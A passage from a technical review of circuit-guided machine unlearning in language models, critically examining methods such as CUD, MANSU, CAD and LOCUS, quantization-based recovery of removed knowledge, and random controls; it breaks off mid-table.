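| None | 84.0 | 83.4 |
| Whole language model | 60.0 | 73.5 |
| MLP layers with the largest effects | 50.0 | 76.8 |
| MLP layers with middling effects | 66.0 | 72.3 |
| MLP layers with the smallest effects | 16.0 | 17.2 |
| Random MLP layers | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Attention layers with the largest effects | 74.0 | 76.5 |

The last row supports the two-stage account, since training the attention layers that seem to do the extraction removed little. The random control is harder to interpret because it destroyed the model's ability to answer. The comparison therefore doesn't hold the amount of forgetting equal, and a gentler update to the same layers might have done better. All the results come from a single run.

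Adding the second loss lowered accuracy on the forgotten people to 36.0%, while accuracy on the others was 74.9%. In a relearning test, the researchers retrained the model on some of the forgotten people and measured its accuracy on the rest. That accuracy rose by an average of 2.3 points after PAVA, compared with 8.7 points after preference optimisation on all layers. The two methods differ in both the layers they change and PAVA's extra loss, so the test does not show which difference helped.

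The study supports the distinction between lookup and extraction, but it is evidence against a general rule that output tracing leads to the wrong stage. Ko and colleagues found their lookup layers with causal tracing, one of the methods Guo and colleagues criticise. However, Ko and colleagues ranked only MLP layers at the image tokens. At the last token, the same method points to attention. The choice of components and positions to compare may therefore matter as much as whether the score measures the output.

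Names and faces also use separate layers, so an edit that removes a person's facts from one route may leave them intact in the other. Ko and colleagues unlearned people by name and then by face in LLaVA-1.5-7B. When they trained only the matching MLP layers in each step, accuracy on questions about the forgotten faces fell from 72% to 38%, while accuracy on name questions about other people fell from 36% to 34%. Training the whole language model in both steps lowered accuracy on the forgotten faces only to 64% and halved accuracy on name questions about other people.

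The models may not have learned these people well in the first place. *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (2026) reports much stronger causal traces in early layers after training on its own benchmark, ReMem, than after training on MLLMU-Bench, which Ko and colleagues used for most of their experiments. Ko and colleagues also ran PAVA on ReMem, where it cut exact answers about the forgotten person from 93% to 37% and kept 96% of those about other people. Preference optimisation on all layers cut exact answers about the forgotten person further, to 23%, but kept only 70% of those about other people.

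## Using circuits to predict which facts resist removal and to check that removal lasts

The same unlearning method can remove one fact and leave another almost intact. In *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) asked whether they could use a model's circuits to predict which facts will be hard to remove. Three of the four researchers also worked on CURE.

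### Scoring difficulty before the update

Their score, Circuit-guided Unlearning Difficulty (CUD), compares an example's circuit with two reference circuits, one for examples that are easy to unlearn and one for examples that are hard. To choose the reference examples, they run unlearning with five random seeds and keep a small group on which the model's loss ends up high every time (easy) and another on which it stays low every time (hard). They then use attribution patching on the original model to find the circuit for each group.

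Each circuit becomes a list of ones and zeros that records which edges it contains. If an example's circuit has similarity $s_E$ to the easy reference and $s_H$ to the hard one, its score is

$$\text{CUD} = \frac{1 - s_E}{(1 - s_E) + (1 - s_H)}$$

An example whose circuit has a similarity of 0.8 to the easy reference and 0.6 to the hard one scores 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. Swapping the similarities gives 0.67. An example with a similarity of 0.1 to both references scores 0.5, and so does one with a similarity of 0.9 to both. A score near 0.5 can therefore mean average difficulty or a poor match to both references.

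CUD can score each new example without unlearning, but building its references requires running unlearning repeatedly, which took about an hour for a forget set of 10% of the data. Cheng and colleagues' description of CUD as a score that needs no unlearning therefore applies only to the scoring step. The unlearning loss used to build the references also affects the scores somewhat, since scores based on two different losses had a correlation of 0.76.

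### How well the score predicts outcomes

Cheng and colleagues used CUD to pick an easy and a hard forget set from TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. They then ran four unlearning methods on Llama-3.2-1B without changing the methods' settings. The table shows how much each method made the model forget, on a scale where the original model scores 22 and higher is better. UNDIAL trains a model to imitate its own predictions after lowering the scores of the words it should forget.

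| Method | Hard set | Standard set | Easy set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 33.2 | 43.4 | 50.4 |
| NPO | 35.7 | 54.0 | 57.9 |
| SimNPO | 47.9 | 65.5 | 67.3 |
| UNDIAL | 57.9 | 68.3 | 68.6 |

Forgetting was on average 14.1 points weaker on the hard set than on the standard set, and 3.3 points stronger on the easy set. Unlearning the hard set also lowered the model's score on retained material by 2.4 points more.

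CUD can therefore separate groups of examples, and its ranking held for all four methods. Cheng and colleagues did not correlate individual scores with individual results, so it is unknown how well CUD predicts the outcome for a single fact. They also give only one starting value, 22, for all three sets. If the model had memorised the hard examples better to begin with, part of the gap would have existed before unlearning. Comparing CUD with the model's original loss on each example, which takes one forward pass to compute, would show whether the circuits add predictive information beyond the loss.

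Cheng and colleagues compared CUD with an earlier difficulty score, which rates an example as hard if small random changes to the weights barely affect its probability. The correlation was −0.27. They conclude that the two scores capture different things. But both are supposed to measure difficulty, so a negative correlation means that at least one is often wrong.

Text length was almost uncorrelated with the score (−0.02). The researchers also ruled out vocabulary as an influence because the most frequent words in the easy and hard groups formed no common topic. However, most of the frequent word pairs were authors' names, such as "Kalkidan Abera" in the hard group and "Elvin Mammadov" in the easy one. CUD may therefore partly reflect which author a question is about.

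Results for recommendation models show the same pattern but are hard to interpret. The column for forgetting seems to contain the AUC, and the column for general knowledge seems to contain the percentage divergence from a retrained model. If so, the divergence with GPT-2 was 1.67% for the easy set, 1.91% for the standard set and 2.21% for the hard set.

### How the circuits of easy and hard facts differ

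Circuits for easy examples more often contained edges between early MLP layers, and circuits for hard examples more often contained edges between later layers or straight to the output. The model has 16 layers, numbered from 0. These edges are among those with the largest differences:

| Edge | Share of easy circuits (%) | Share of hard circuits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MLP 2 → MLP 6 | 46.6 | 22.6 |
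| Embeddings → MLP 1 | 50.6 | 29.3 |
| MLP 6 → MLP 12 | 13.3 | 30.6 |
| MLP 9 → output | 20.0 | 36.0 |

Easy circuits also reused a few edges, while hard ones drew on a wider range of rarely used edges. Cheng and colleagues suggest that an update can disrupt a few shared edges more easily than many scattered ones. This would fit Nief and colleagues' evidence that models can recall some facts late, near the output, as well as early.

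Every edge in the table occurs in both groups, so the groups differ only in degree, and the differences are only correlations. Ablating the late edges before unlearning would test whether they make the hard examples difficult to remove. If they do, those examples should become easier to remove.

### Why compression can restore removed knowledge

Removed knowledge can also come back without any further training. People often compress a model before they run it by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which is called quantization. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software rounds each weight to the nearest available one. In the simplest scheme, with $N$ bits,

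$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.8, and unlearning moves another weight from 0.31 to 0.33. With 4 bits, the rounding step is 0.1, so both values become 0.3 and the change disappears. With 8 bits, the step is 0.00625, so the values become 0.3125 and 0.33125.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, measured the effect on models that had learned BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. They found that unlearning methods with a retain loss left on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to remove, and that 4-bit compression raised this to 83%. The table shows how closely the models' continuations matched the text of the novels (100 is a perfect match):

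| Model | Uncompressed | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, predictions on the retain set held steady | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO with retain loss | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The retrained model shows that compression doesn't create this knowledge, so the text must still have been recoverable from the unlearned weights. Unlearning by gradient ascent alone survived compression, but it had also reduced the model's score on retained material to zero. Two 4-bit schemes that use sample text to limit rounding errors restored about as much of the news articles as simple rounding did.

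Zhang and colleagues blame the small learning rates that developers use to protect the model's other abilities. Their method, SURE, uses a larger learning rate but updates only the modules with the largest forget gradients. Combined with gradient ascent and a retain loss, SURE lowered the 4-bit model's match with the novels from 17.9 to 0. But it also lowered the uncompressed model's score on general trivia questions from 6.7 to 0, and on a truthfulness test from 35.1 to 0.2. Other combinations did less damage, and the results depended heavily on the settings.

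### How far the changes fall short of a rounding step

Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, estimate how large a change each weight can undergo. Suppose an update moves each of $n$ weights by an amount $a$. If $\bar F$ is the average sensitivity of the retain loss to a weight, the loss rises by about $\tfrac{1}{2} n \bar F a^2$. Keeping this rise below a limit $\epsilon$ requires

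$$a \le \sqrt{\frac{2\epsilon}{n \bar F}}$$

For Llama-3.1-8B, setting $n = 8.03 \times 10^9$, $\epsilon = 0.02$ and $\bar F = 1$ gives an estimated weight change of about $2.2 \times 10^{-6}$. The estimated rounding step is $8.4 \times 10^{-4}$, some 380 times larger. The measured changes were also well below the rounding step. Gradient ascent on the whole model moved weights by $1.2 \times 10^{-6}$ on average, and gradient ascent on three MLP layers moved them by $2.1 \times 10^{-5}$.

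However, a change much smaller than a rounding step can still alter a weight's rounded value if the weight already lies close to a boundary. If weights are spread evenly between boundaries, changing each by 1/700 of a step shifts the rounded value of about one in 700 by a whole step. Compression then turns billions of tiny changes into millions of larger ones, so some of the forgetting may survive.

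Sadhu and colleagues' results are mixed. Compressing Llama-3.1-8B after gradient ascent raised its accuracy on the biology part of WMDP from 26.0% to 31.0%, but compressing it after SimNPO left its accuracy at 25.0%. Compressing Qwen-3-8B after SimNPO raised its accuracy on the cybersecurity part from 27.0% to 40.3%.

### MANSU: enlarging the changes inside a circuit

Sadhu and colleagues designed their method, MANSU, so that its changes would survive rounding. It has three steps:

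1. Score the model's edges with EAP-IG on 50 forget questions, and rank the MLP layers by the total score of the edges leading into them. The ten highest in Llama-3.1-8B were layers 30, 14, 31, 19, 29, 15, 20, 16, 21 and 17, but the main results use only the first five.
2. Train those layers by gradient ascent on the forget questions, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on MMLU questions. A mask blocks updates to weights that the retain set depends on. These are the weights with a high Fisher value, the average squared gradient of the log probability on retained examples.
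3. After training, find every weight whose total change is smaller than the rounding step $\delta$, and enlarge the change to $\delta$ in the same direction.

For the last step, the rule is

$$\Delta\theta_i \leftarrow \Delta\theta_i \cdot \frac{\delta}{|\Delta\theta_i|} \quad \text{whenever } 0 < |\Delta\theta_i| < \delta$$

so a change of 0.00002 becomes 0.00084. An appendix contradicts this and describes small changes being set to zero. That can't be how the method produced its results. Training lasts at most 30 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, and the optimiser moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, or about $3 \times 10^{-5}$ in total. Nearly every change would be below the threshold, and zeroing them would undo the edit. If the method enlarges them instead, nearly all the edited weights move by the same amount, and training decides only which weights move and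 in which direction.

This last step also reveals a problem with the estimate of how much change a model can tolerate. MANSU changes about 3.2% of the weights, or 257 million. By the formula above, moving that many weights by a full step would raise the retain loss by about 90, when the limit was 0.02. That would destroy the model, which did not happen, so the assumed sensitivity must be far too high for these weights.

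The enlargement also does not guarantee that a change survives. The 4-bit format in these tests, NF4, spaces its 16 values unevenly, with the narrowest gaps near zero. Sadhu and colleagues set $\delta$ to about 70% of the narrowest gap, so an enlarged change usually crosses a boundary but may not.

### Results and their inconsistencies

The table shows results, in per cent, for Llama-3.1-8B on WMDP biology. LUNAR retrains one MLP matrix to move the model's activations towards those it has when it cannot answer.

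| Method | WMDP biology | After 4-bit compression | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.3 | – | 60.3 |
| MANSU | 43.0 | 39.0 | 57.3 |
| NPO | 44.3 | 42.3 | 56.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 26.0 | 31.0 | 23.5 |
| SimNPO | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.5 |
| LUNAR | 62.1 | 63.8 | 57.1 |

MANSU's forgetting survived compression, and accuracy fell by another four points. A drop of that size is weak evidence on its own, but compression lowered accuracy in all eight combinations of model and dataset in the main tests. The remaining knowledge is a bigger concern, since an accuracy of 39% is far above the 25% expected from guessing. Qwen-3-8B's accuracy fell only from 80.3% to 61.7%, and then to 58.1% after compression.

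NPO did almost as well on biology without a circuit or any enlargement. On the chemistry part of WMDP, it removed more knowledge than MANSU, with accuracy after compression of 22.7% compared with MANSU's 30.7%, though its MMLU score was 4.6 points lower. MANSU also lowered accuracy on the WMDP questions that the model was supposed to retain from 76.3% to 52.3%, a loss of 24 points, when Sadhu and colleagues had set a limit of two.

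It is unclear how much general knowledge MANSU preserved. The results above imply a loss of 3.0 points on MMLU, but other parts of the paper give losses of 7.5 and 11.5 points. In a table that varies the size of $\delta$, the MMLU score equals 60.3 minus the listed loss in every row except the one for the main setting. That row lists a score of 57.3%, but its listed loss of 11.5 points implies 48.8%. If 48.8% is correct, NPO preserved much more general knowledge than MANSU.

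The baselines have the same problem. SimNPO's MMLU score on Llama is 29.5% in the main results but 55.3% in an appendix, where its WMDP score is 24.3%. With the appendix figures, SimNPO would have removed nearly all the measured knowledge with only a small drop in MMLU score, making it clearly better than MANSU. MMLU is also a favourable test for MANSU, which trains on other MMLU questions to preserve the model's general knowledge and uses the MMLU score to choose which checkpoint to keep.

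### What the ablations say about the circuit

Sadhu and colleagues removed or replaced one part of MANSU at a time on WMDP biology. The third column is the change in accuracy after compression, in percentage points:

| Version | WMDP biology (%) | Change after compression | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 43.0 | −4.0 | 57.3 |
| No enlargement | 51.3 | −0.8 | 47.1 |
| No mask | 45.1 | −1.9 | 44.9 |
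| Five random MLP layers | 50.0 | −2.4 | 47.0 |
| Five lowest-ranked MLP layers | 55.1 | +2.8 | 45.1 |
| Masking and enlargement on the whole model | 69.7 | +1.3 | 44.3 |

The random control partly supports the choice of layers. Random layers produced less forgetting and a lower MMLU score than the full method. But they still lowered accuracy by 26 points, compared with 33 for the full method, and that forgetting also survived compression. The comparison used a single random draw, so another five layers might have done better or worse. The full method's advantage on MMLU is also uncertain, since it nearly disappears if that method's true score was 48.8%.

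The enlargement seems to matter less than the theory implies. Accuracy did not recover under compression even without it, and accuracy still rose after edits to the lowest-ranked layers and to the whole model despite the enlargement.

The search may also have been unable to find where the model retrieves its knowledge of biology. Each pair of prompts contained the same question and differed only in the answer at the end. A transformer processes text from left to right, so its activations before the answer are identical in both runs. Because attribution patching gives identical activations a score of zero, only the components that process the answer can receive a nonzero score.

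This could explain why three of the five chosen layers are the last three in the model. Guo and colleagues located the lookup of sports facts in layers 2 to 8 of a similar Llama model, and none of MANSU's ten layers is in that range. The results from Guo and colleagues suggest that an edit to late layers may fail when someone rewords the question or retrains the model. Sadhu and colleagues ran no relearning test, so they showed only that the forgetting survives compression.

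### Circuit Attribution Divergence

To check whether an edit dismantled a circuit or left it intact behind a changed output, Sadhu and colleagues run EAP-IG again on the edited model. Let $s_e(\theta)$ be the score of edge $e$ in the original model and $s_e(\theta')$ its score after unlearning. Circuit Attribution Divergence (CAD) is the total change across the circuit's edges as a share of their original scores:

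$$\text{CAD} = \frac{\sum_{e} |s_e(\theta) - s_e(\theta')|}{\sum_{e} |s_e(\theta)|}$$

They read a value near 0 as an intact circuit, a value near 1 as a dismantled one, and a higher value as a sign that some edges now have the opposite effect. A circuit with two edges, which originally score 3 and 1, shows why this reading is unsafe:

| Scores after unlearning | CAD |
|---|---|
| 3 and 1 (unchanged) | 0 |
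| 0 and 0 (no effect left) | 1 |
| 6 and 2 (twice the effect) | 1 |
| −3 and −1 (reversed) | 2 |

A circuit that has become twice as influential gets the same value as one that has stopped working.

CAD also can't reliably serve its main purpose, which is to distinguish erasure from suppression. An edge's score depends on a gradient that passes back through all later layers. If an edit blocked the signal in one late layer, the gradient would fall to zero, and so would the score of every earlier edge that relied on that layer. CAD would then be close to 1, even though the earlier weights were unchanged and someone could restore the knowledge by reversing the block.

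Two companion measures record how far the model's activations move on forget questions, inside the circuit (AS-C) and outside it (AS-NC). For a set $S$ of components,

$$\text{AS}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \frac{\|\text{act}_i(\theta') - \text{act}_i(\theta)\|}{\|\text{act}_i(\theta)\|}$$

Sadhu and colleagues look for a high CAD with a low AS-NC, which they take to mean that the edit changed the circuit and little else. On WMDP biology in Llama-3.1-8B:

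| Edit | CAD | AS-C | AS-NC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MANSU | 1.143 | 0.412 | 0.138 |
| MANSU on five random layers | 0.743 | – | 0.394 |
| SimNPO | 1.433 | 1.433 | 0.870 |
| NPO | 0.849 | 0.849 | 0.509 |
| LUNAR | 0.041 | 1.187 | 0.312 |

SimNPO had the highest CAD, although its MMLU score in the main results was close to chance. CAD alone therefore can't distinguish a precise edit from a badly damaged model. SimNPO's high AS-NC reveals the damage, but an ordinary test of the model's abilities would too.

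CAD and AS-C are identical to three decimal places for every baseline except LUNAR, including SimNPO and NPO, on every dataset and both main models. Sadhu and colleagues explain that both measures respond to the same disturbance. But one compares attribution scores and the other activations, so exact agreement is very unlikely. The two columns probably contain the same measurement, which would leave no independent AS-C value for those methods.

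### Reading a concept in the weights

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, look for particular concepts in the weights without finding a circuit. The output of an MLP layer is a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a number that depends on the input:

$$o = \sum_j m_j v_j$$

The vectors $v_j$ are part of the model's weights. Multiplying a vector by the matrix that produces the logits shows which tokens it promotes. For one vector, the top tokens included "Harry", "Hog", "Herm", "wand" and "Ministry", so the researchers labelled it a concept vector for Harry Potter.

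Llama-2 7B has 352,256 such vectors. Hong and colleagues discarded 30% of them with a simple score, had GPT-4 rate how clearly the top 200 tokens of each remaining vector expressed a concept, and then chose the clearest by hand. To test the labels, they added random noise to each chosen vector and asked the model about that vector's concept and five others. They kept the vector only if the answers about its concept changed much more than the rest. This left 285 vectors across Llama-2 7B and OLMo 7B.

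After unlearning with gradient ascent, gradient ascent with a retain loss, or NPO, these vectors in Llama-2 7B had a cosine similarity of 0.999 to the originals and kept almost all their top tokens, yet the models gave different answers about the concepts. When jailbreaks brought the old answers back, the numbers $m_j$ that multiply the concept vectors rose again. This is good evidence that the methods had suppressed the knowledge, and it fits with the tiny weight changes that compression can reverse.

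Passing this test doesn't prove that a concept is gone, because one vector may hold only part of it. Hong and colleagues treat changing the vector as necessary but not sufficient for unlearning. They also selected concepts that each have a clear vector of their own, and hazardous knowledge spread over many vectors may not have such a vector.

### Whether the checks are circular

MANSU uses EAP-IG to choose which layers to edit, and CAD uses the same method to judge the edit. The check is only partly circular, because the edit could have left the scores unchanged. A high CAD is therefore some evidence that the edit affected its target. It can't show that the target was right, because if EAP-IG missed the layers that retrieve the biology knowledge, CAD will miss them too.

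Comparisons between methods are less fair, because a method that edits the highest-scoring layers has an advantage over the random control on a test of how much those layers' scores change. LACUNA avoids this kind of circularity by using knowledge with a known location.

Hong and colleagues' test has a similar problem with Needle, one of their baselines. Needle damages the concept vectors directly, so it is bound to do well on a test that measures changes to them. Hong and colleagues call it an "oracle baseline" for this reason on the project's website, *ConceptVectors Benchmark*. Needle's better resistance to jailbreaks is more informative, because the jailbreak test depends on the model's answers.

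Concept vectors are the easiest of these tools for an auditor to understand. Anyone with the weights can list a vector's top tokens before and after an edit and see whether "wand" and "Ministry" are still among them. CUD and CAD reduce a circuit to one number, and the circuit's edges have no labels explaining what they compute. MANSU identifies the five layers it changed, but each contains about 176 million weights.

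A check can avoid relying on the search method by comparing the edited model with one that never learned the facts. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, do this with three models: the original, the unlearned one and one trained only on the retain set. They copy the retain-only model's activations at layer $l$ into the original model and measure how far the log probability of the forgotten answer drops ($\Delta^{(1)}_l$). Then they do the same with the unlearned model's activations ($\Delta^{(2)}_l$). Using only layers where the first drop exceeds 0.05, they compute

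$$\text{UDS} = \frac{\sum_l \Delta^{(1)}_l \cdot \text{clip}\big(\Delta^{(2)}_l / \Delta^{(1)}_l,\ 0,\ 1\big)}{\sum_l \Delta^{(1)}_l}$$

where clip limits the ratio to between 0 and 1. If two layers have first drops of 0.5 and 1.5 and second drops of 0.1 and 0.9, the score is 1.0/2.0 = 0.5, so about half of the knowledge is gone.

Kim and colleagues object to patching activations into a model that can already state the fact, because its later layers may produce the answer on their own. Comparison with the retain-only model helps because the same original model receives both sets of activations. Any answer it can produce without them therefore affects both measurements.

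Lee and colleagues tested 20 measures on small Llama models, some of which had learned TOFU's forget set. Their own measure separated the two groups best, with an AUROC of 0.971. A measure based on Fisher values scored 0.712, and one that compares the overall geometry of activations scored 0.648. AS-C and AS-NC also measure how far activations have moved, so they may be equally poor at detecting what a model still knows.

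An auditor can also use the score to find which facts a method failed to remove. In a model trained to answer "I don't know", it averaged 0.624 for yes-or-no questions but less than 0.05 for names, book titles and every other kind of answer. The main practical obstacle is that the score uses a retain-only model, which nobody has for knowledge from pretraining. Leaving that model out barely changed the ranking of 150 unlearned models (rank correlation 0.994). However, the score then has no fixed maximum, so an auditor could tell which of two models had forgotten more but not whether either had forgotten enough.

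## Whether finding the right components is what helps

A circuit-guided edit may work well because the circuit identifies the components that hold the unwanted knowledge, so the edit leaves the rest of the model alone. It may also work well because it changes few weights and so does little harm, in which case editing another set of the same size would have worked as well. CLUE includes no random control, so its results fit either explanation.

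### What a random control can separate

Suppose several edits produce the same amount of forgetting, and let $D$ be the damage each does to the model's other abilities. The benefit of using a circuit then splits into two parts:

$$D_{\text{all}} - D_{\text{circuit}} = \underbrace{(D_{\text{all}} - D_{\text{random}})}_{\text{from changing fewer weights}} + \underbrace{(D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{circuit}})}_{\text{from choosing them well}}$$

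When an experiment compares training a circuit only with training the whole model, the result combines the effect of training fewer components with the effect of choosing the right ones. A further comparison with a random set of components of the same size shows how much of the result comes from the choice of components.

The amount of forgetting has to be equal, or the comparison can point the wrong way. Take an invented model with 1,000 weights, of which 100 hold an unwanted fact. Changing one of those 100 by one unit adds 10 to forgetting, and changing any other weight adds nothing. The damage from each weight is the square of its change. A random 100 weights will include about ten of the important ones:

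| Weights changed | Change per weight | Forgetting | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 at random | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 at random | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| The 100 that hold the fact | 1 | 1,000 | 100 |

When each weight changes by the same amount, training the random set appears to do a tenth as much damage as training everything, but it does ten times as much when the two are compared at equal forgetting. Real models don't follow this pattern as neatly, partly because training the whole model often goes further than it needs to, and restricting the update limits that excess.

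The random set should also have the same mix of attention and MLP components as the circuit, since the two types differ in size. The comparison should use several random sets, rather than the single one in MANSU's ablation.

### Why a successful edit proves little

Doubts about localization began with methods that edit facts. Researchers often checked that they had found the right component by editing it and seeing whether the model's behaviour changed. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) objected that this check doesn't show whether edits work better where the localization signal is stronger, whether the behaviour could be changed without editing that component, or whether another component would have been a better choice. In their experiments, causal tracing did not predict which layer was best to edit.

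A model recalls a fact through a series of steps, and disrupting any one of them can prevent it from giving the answer. Causal tracing finds places where restoring a signal brings the answer back, but changing the weights may work better elsewhere.

Lee, Hwang, Lim and Kim asked the same question about unlearning in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (2025), which examines methods that attribute knowledge to particular parameters. Later researchers differ in how strongly they state the result. Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, take it to mean that the attributed parameters are not necessarily the only ones that can produce effective forgetting. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, cite it and Hase and colleagues' paper as showing no causal link between success and targeting the parameters that localization selects. Under Das and Roy's weaker reading,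 a localized edit could still be the better choice, for example because it does less damage.

### Circuits that move during training

A circuit describes the model before the edit. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, released in May 2026, Chen and colleagues asked whether that description still applies once training begins. If training would naturally build the new behaviour in components that don't matter yet, freezing everything outside the old circuit prevents it from doing so.

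They fine-tuned all the weights of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on a target task while also training on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, to preserve that ability. They searched for the target task's circuit again and again as training went on. If $I_e$ is the effect of patching edge $e$, the distance between the circuits before and after an update is

$$\text{distance} = \sum_e \big|I_e(\theta) - I_e(\theta')\big|$$

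scaled by the range of effects on that task. The table covers two tasks that they class as skills and two that they class as knowledge, all in Mistral-7B. The middle columns give the share of the model's attention and MLP components that belong to the circuit. Distances are in units of $10^{-5}$.

| Task | Attention in circuit (%) | MLP in circuit (%) | Attention distance | MLP distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
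| Continue a repeated phrase (induction) | 75.4 | 6.3 | 1.65 | 0.84 |
| Reverse a list | 64.3 | 9.4 | 1.54 | 0.74 |
| Facts from FEVER | 33.7 | 40.6 | 1.15 | 0.46 |
| Facts from zsRE | 36.9 | 56.3 | 1.20 | 0.41 |

Attention components moved more than MLP components on all four tasks, and both moved less on the factual ones. On a task about gendered pronouns, however, MLP components moved more, with a distance of 0.95 compared with 0.89 for attention. The distance may also be inflated for attention, because it is a sum over edges and a model has far more attention edges than MLP edges.

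When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the model on examples from three tasks that it already answered correctly, its circuits still shifted and its accuracy fell by three to seven points. Some of this movement may be superficial, since Makou and colleagues found that different edges can carry the same mechanism. But even superficial movement is a problem for someone choosing which weights to freeze.

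### 800 circuit components against 800 random ones

Chen and colleagues tested whether the old circuit is a useful guide by training only the 800 components it selected, roughly a fifth of the total. The control was 800 random components with the same ratio of attention to MLP. On arithmetic, both versions did better than training the whole model, and the circuit had no substantial advantage over the random set. When they varied the number of components from 500 to 4,000, accuracy on arithmetic ranged from 71% to 76% with circuits and from 72% to 75% with random sets. They report that the circuit does better than the random set at 3,000 to 3,500 components, but that is close to 80% of the model, and given these ranges the lead can be only a few points.

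Other studies had reported that localization clearly beats random selection for unlearning. Chen and colleagues suspected that this was because unlearning usually targets knowledge in MLP layers, where circuits move least. They compared the biology part of WMDP with induction, which depends mainly on attention. Forgetting is one minus accuracy on the forget task, and "retained" is accuracy on OpenBookQA:

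| Weights trained | Biology: forgetting | Biology: retained | Induction: forgetting | Induction: retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.685 | 0.467 | 0.873 | 0.324 |
| Random components | 0.716 | 0.441 | 0.952 | 0.359 |
| Circuit components | 0.736 | 0.457 | 0.955 | 0.367 |

The circuit beat random components by 2.0 points on forgetting and 1.6 points on retention for biology, compared with 0.3 and 0.8 for induction. The direction of this difference fits the paper's explanation, but the only evidence is a gap of a point or two between two tasks. The biology scores were also already close to 0.75, the value for guessing, which left little room for a bigger gap.

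The three methods also forgot different amounts in the biology tests. The model trained in full forgot the least and retained the most, so it is unclear which method best balanced forgetting and retention. That model also had the fewest conflicts between the forget and retain circuits (1,055, compared with 1,091 when only the circuit was trained and 1,242 when random components were trained), which fits poorly with the view that fewer conflicts lead to better unlearning.

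Chen and colleagues call the success of localization on knowledge tasks an "illusion of effectiveness" because it depends on those circuits happening to stay in place. That stability would be a good reason to use a circuit to remove hazardous knowledge, but the measured benefit is small.

Their most encouraging result came from fine-tuning the whole model on arithmetic, finding the circuit in the fine-tuned model, then going back to the original weights and training only that circuit's components. This improved accuracy on both arithmetic and OpenBookQA by a clear margin. So the choice of components can matter if you know which circuit training will produce. But nobody would have that circuit in practice, because finding it requires the full fine-tuning that localization was supposed to improve on. The result also covers only one task.

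Chen and colleagues suggest that gradients might predict the later circuit, since training follows them. The evidence is mixed. When they trained circuits found by edge attribution patching, the circuit changed less than with Edge Pruning (1.27 against 1.55 on arithmetic). Accuracy was slightly lower on arithmetic (73% against 74%) but higher on pronouns (91% against 84%).

### LOCUS: chosen modules against random ones

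Das and Roy reach a more favourable conclusion in their paper of November 2026. Their method, LOCUS, starts from pairs of questions on the same topic, one hazardous and one harmless. It swaps activations between the two in both directions and scores each layer by

$$C = C_{\text{necessary}} + C_{\text{sufficient}}$$

which adds the results of noising and denoising. LOCUS keeps the top fifth of layers, repeats the test on the attention and MLP blocks inside them, and then on single weight matrices. Within the matrices that survive, the later training may change only a small share of the weights, typically 1%, chosen by the size of each weight times its gradient.

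LOCUS edits the model in two stages. It first finds the directions in which activations on hazardous questions differ from those on harmless ones, excludes the part that overlaps with directions used by ordinary text, and makes the chosen matrices respond less to the rest. It then trains the permitted weights for 100 steps to strengthen the forgetting, using a projection to protect the retained abilities.

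On Qwen3-8B, LOCUS lowered average WMDP accuracy from 62.1% to 38.9% and kept 95.8% of the original performance on five general tests. Gradient ascent on the whole model lowered WMDP accuracy to 39.8% and kept 87.4%. However, the individual test scores imply that gradient ascent kept closer to 79%, so the reported figure may understate LOCUS's lead, or some of the numbers may be wrong. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of localization, because the two methods also differ in nearly every other way.

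Das and Roy tested more directly whether finding the right modules helps, by applying the same edit to an equal number of randomly chosen modules. With small and medium numbers of modules, editing the localized ones generally lowered WMDP accuracy much more than editing random ones, across three models and all three subjects. The gap often narrowed as the number grew, since a large random set is bound to include some of the important modules.

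This shows that the search finds modules with a strong effect on WMDP answers, but not that editing them is less harmful, because the control measured only forgetting. A module that every task depends on, like the universal heads that Bair and colleagues found, would pass the test easily. The matched questions partly guard against this, since a module that responds the same way to both versions gets a low score. Matching the number of modules also doesn't guarantee an equal number of weights, because some matrices are several times larger than others.

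Das and Roy come closer to measuring damage with an ablation. They removed one stage of LOCUS at a time and traced how much general ability each version lost as forgetting increased. In all three models, replacing the localized modules with a "non-specific support" worsened the trade-off between the two more than any other change. They don't explain how they chose the replacement, so we can't easily tell whether it was a fair random control.

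LOCUS seems selective. Removing biology from Qwen3-8B lowered the biology score from 64.8% to 37.8% but left cybersecurity at 61.2% and chemistry at 59.3%, each within a percentage point of its original score. The model therefore hadn't just lost the ability to answer multiple-choice questions.

### Fine-tuning only the circuit's heads

Nur'aini and colleagues used their sentiment circuit to teach a model rather than make it forget, but they too worried that new training could wipe out old skills. They trained only the heads in the circuit that Llama-3.2-1B uses to judge sentiment in Indonesian, plus the small layers that rescale activations. The training data was 25 to 100 examples from each of four related languages, such as Javanese. This updated about 2.4% of the parameters that full fine-tuning changes.

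Their controls are unusually thorough. They trained equally many heads drawn at random from outside the circuit, as well as heads whose scores were near zero or most negative. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The last two columns are tests of other skills in the original language:

| Weights trained | Sentiment, new languages | Sentiment, Indonesian | Emotion | Topic |
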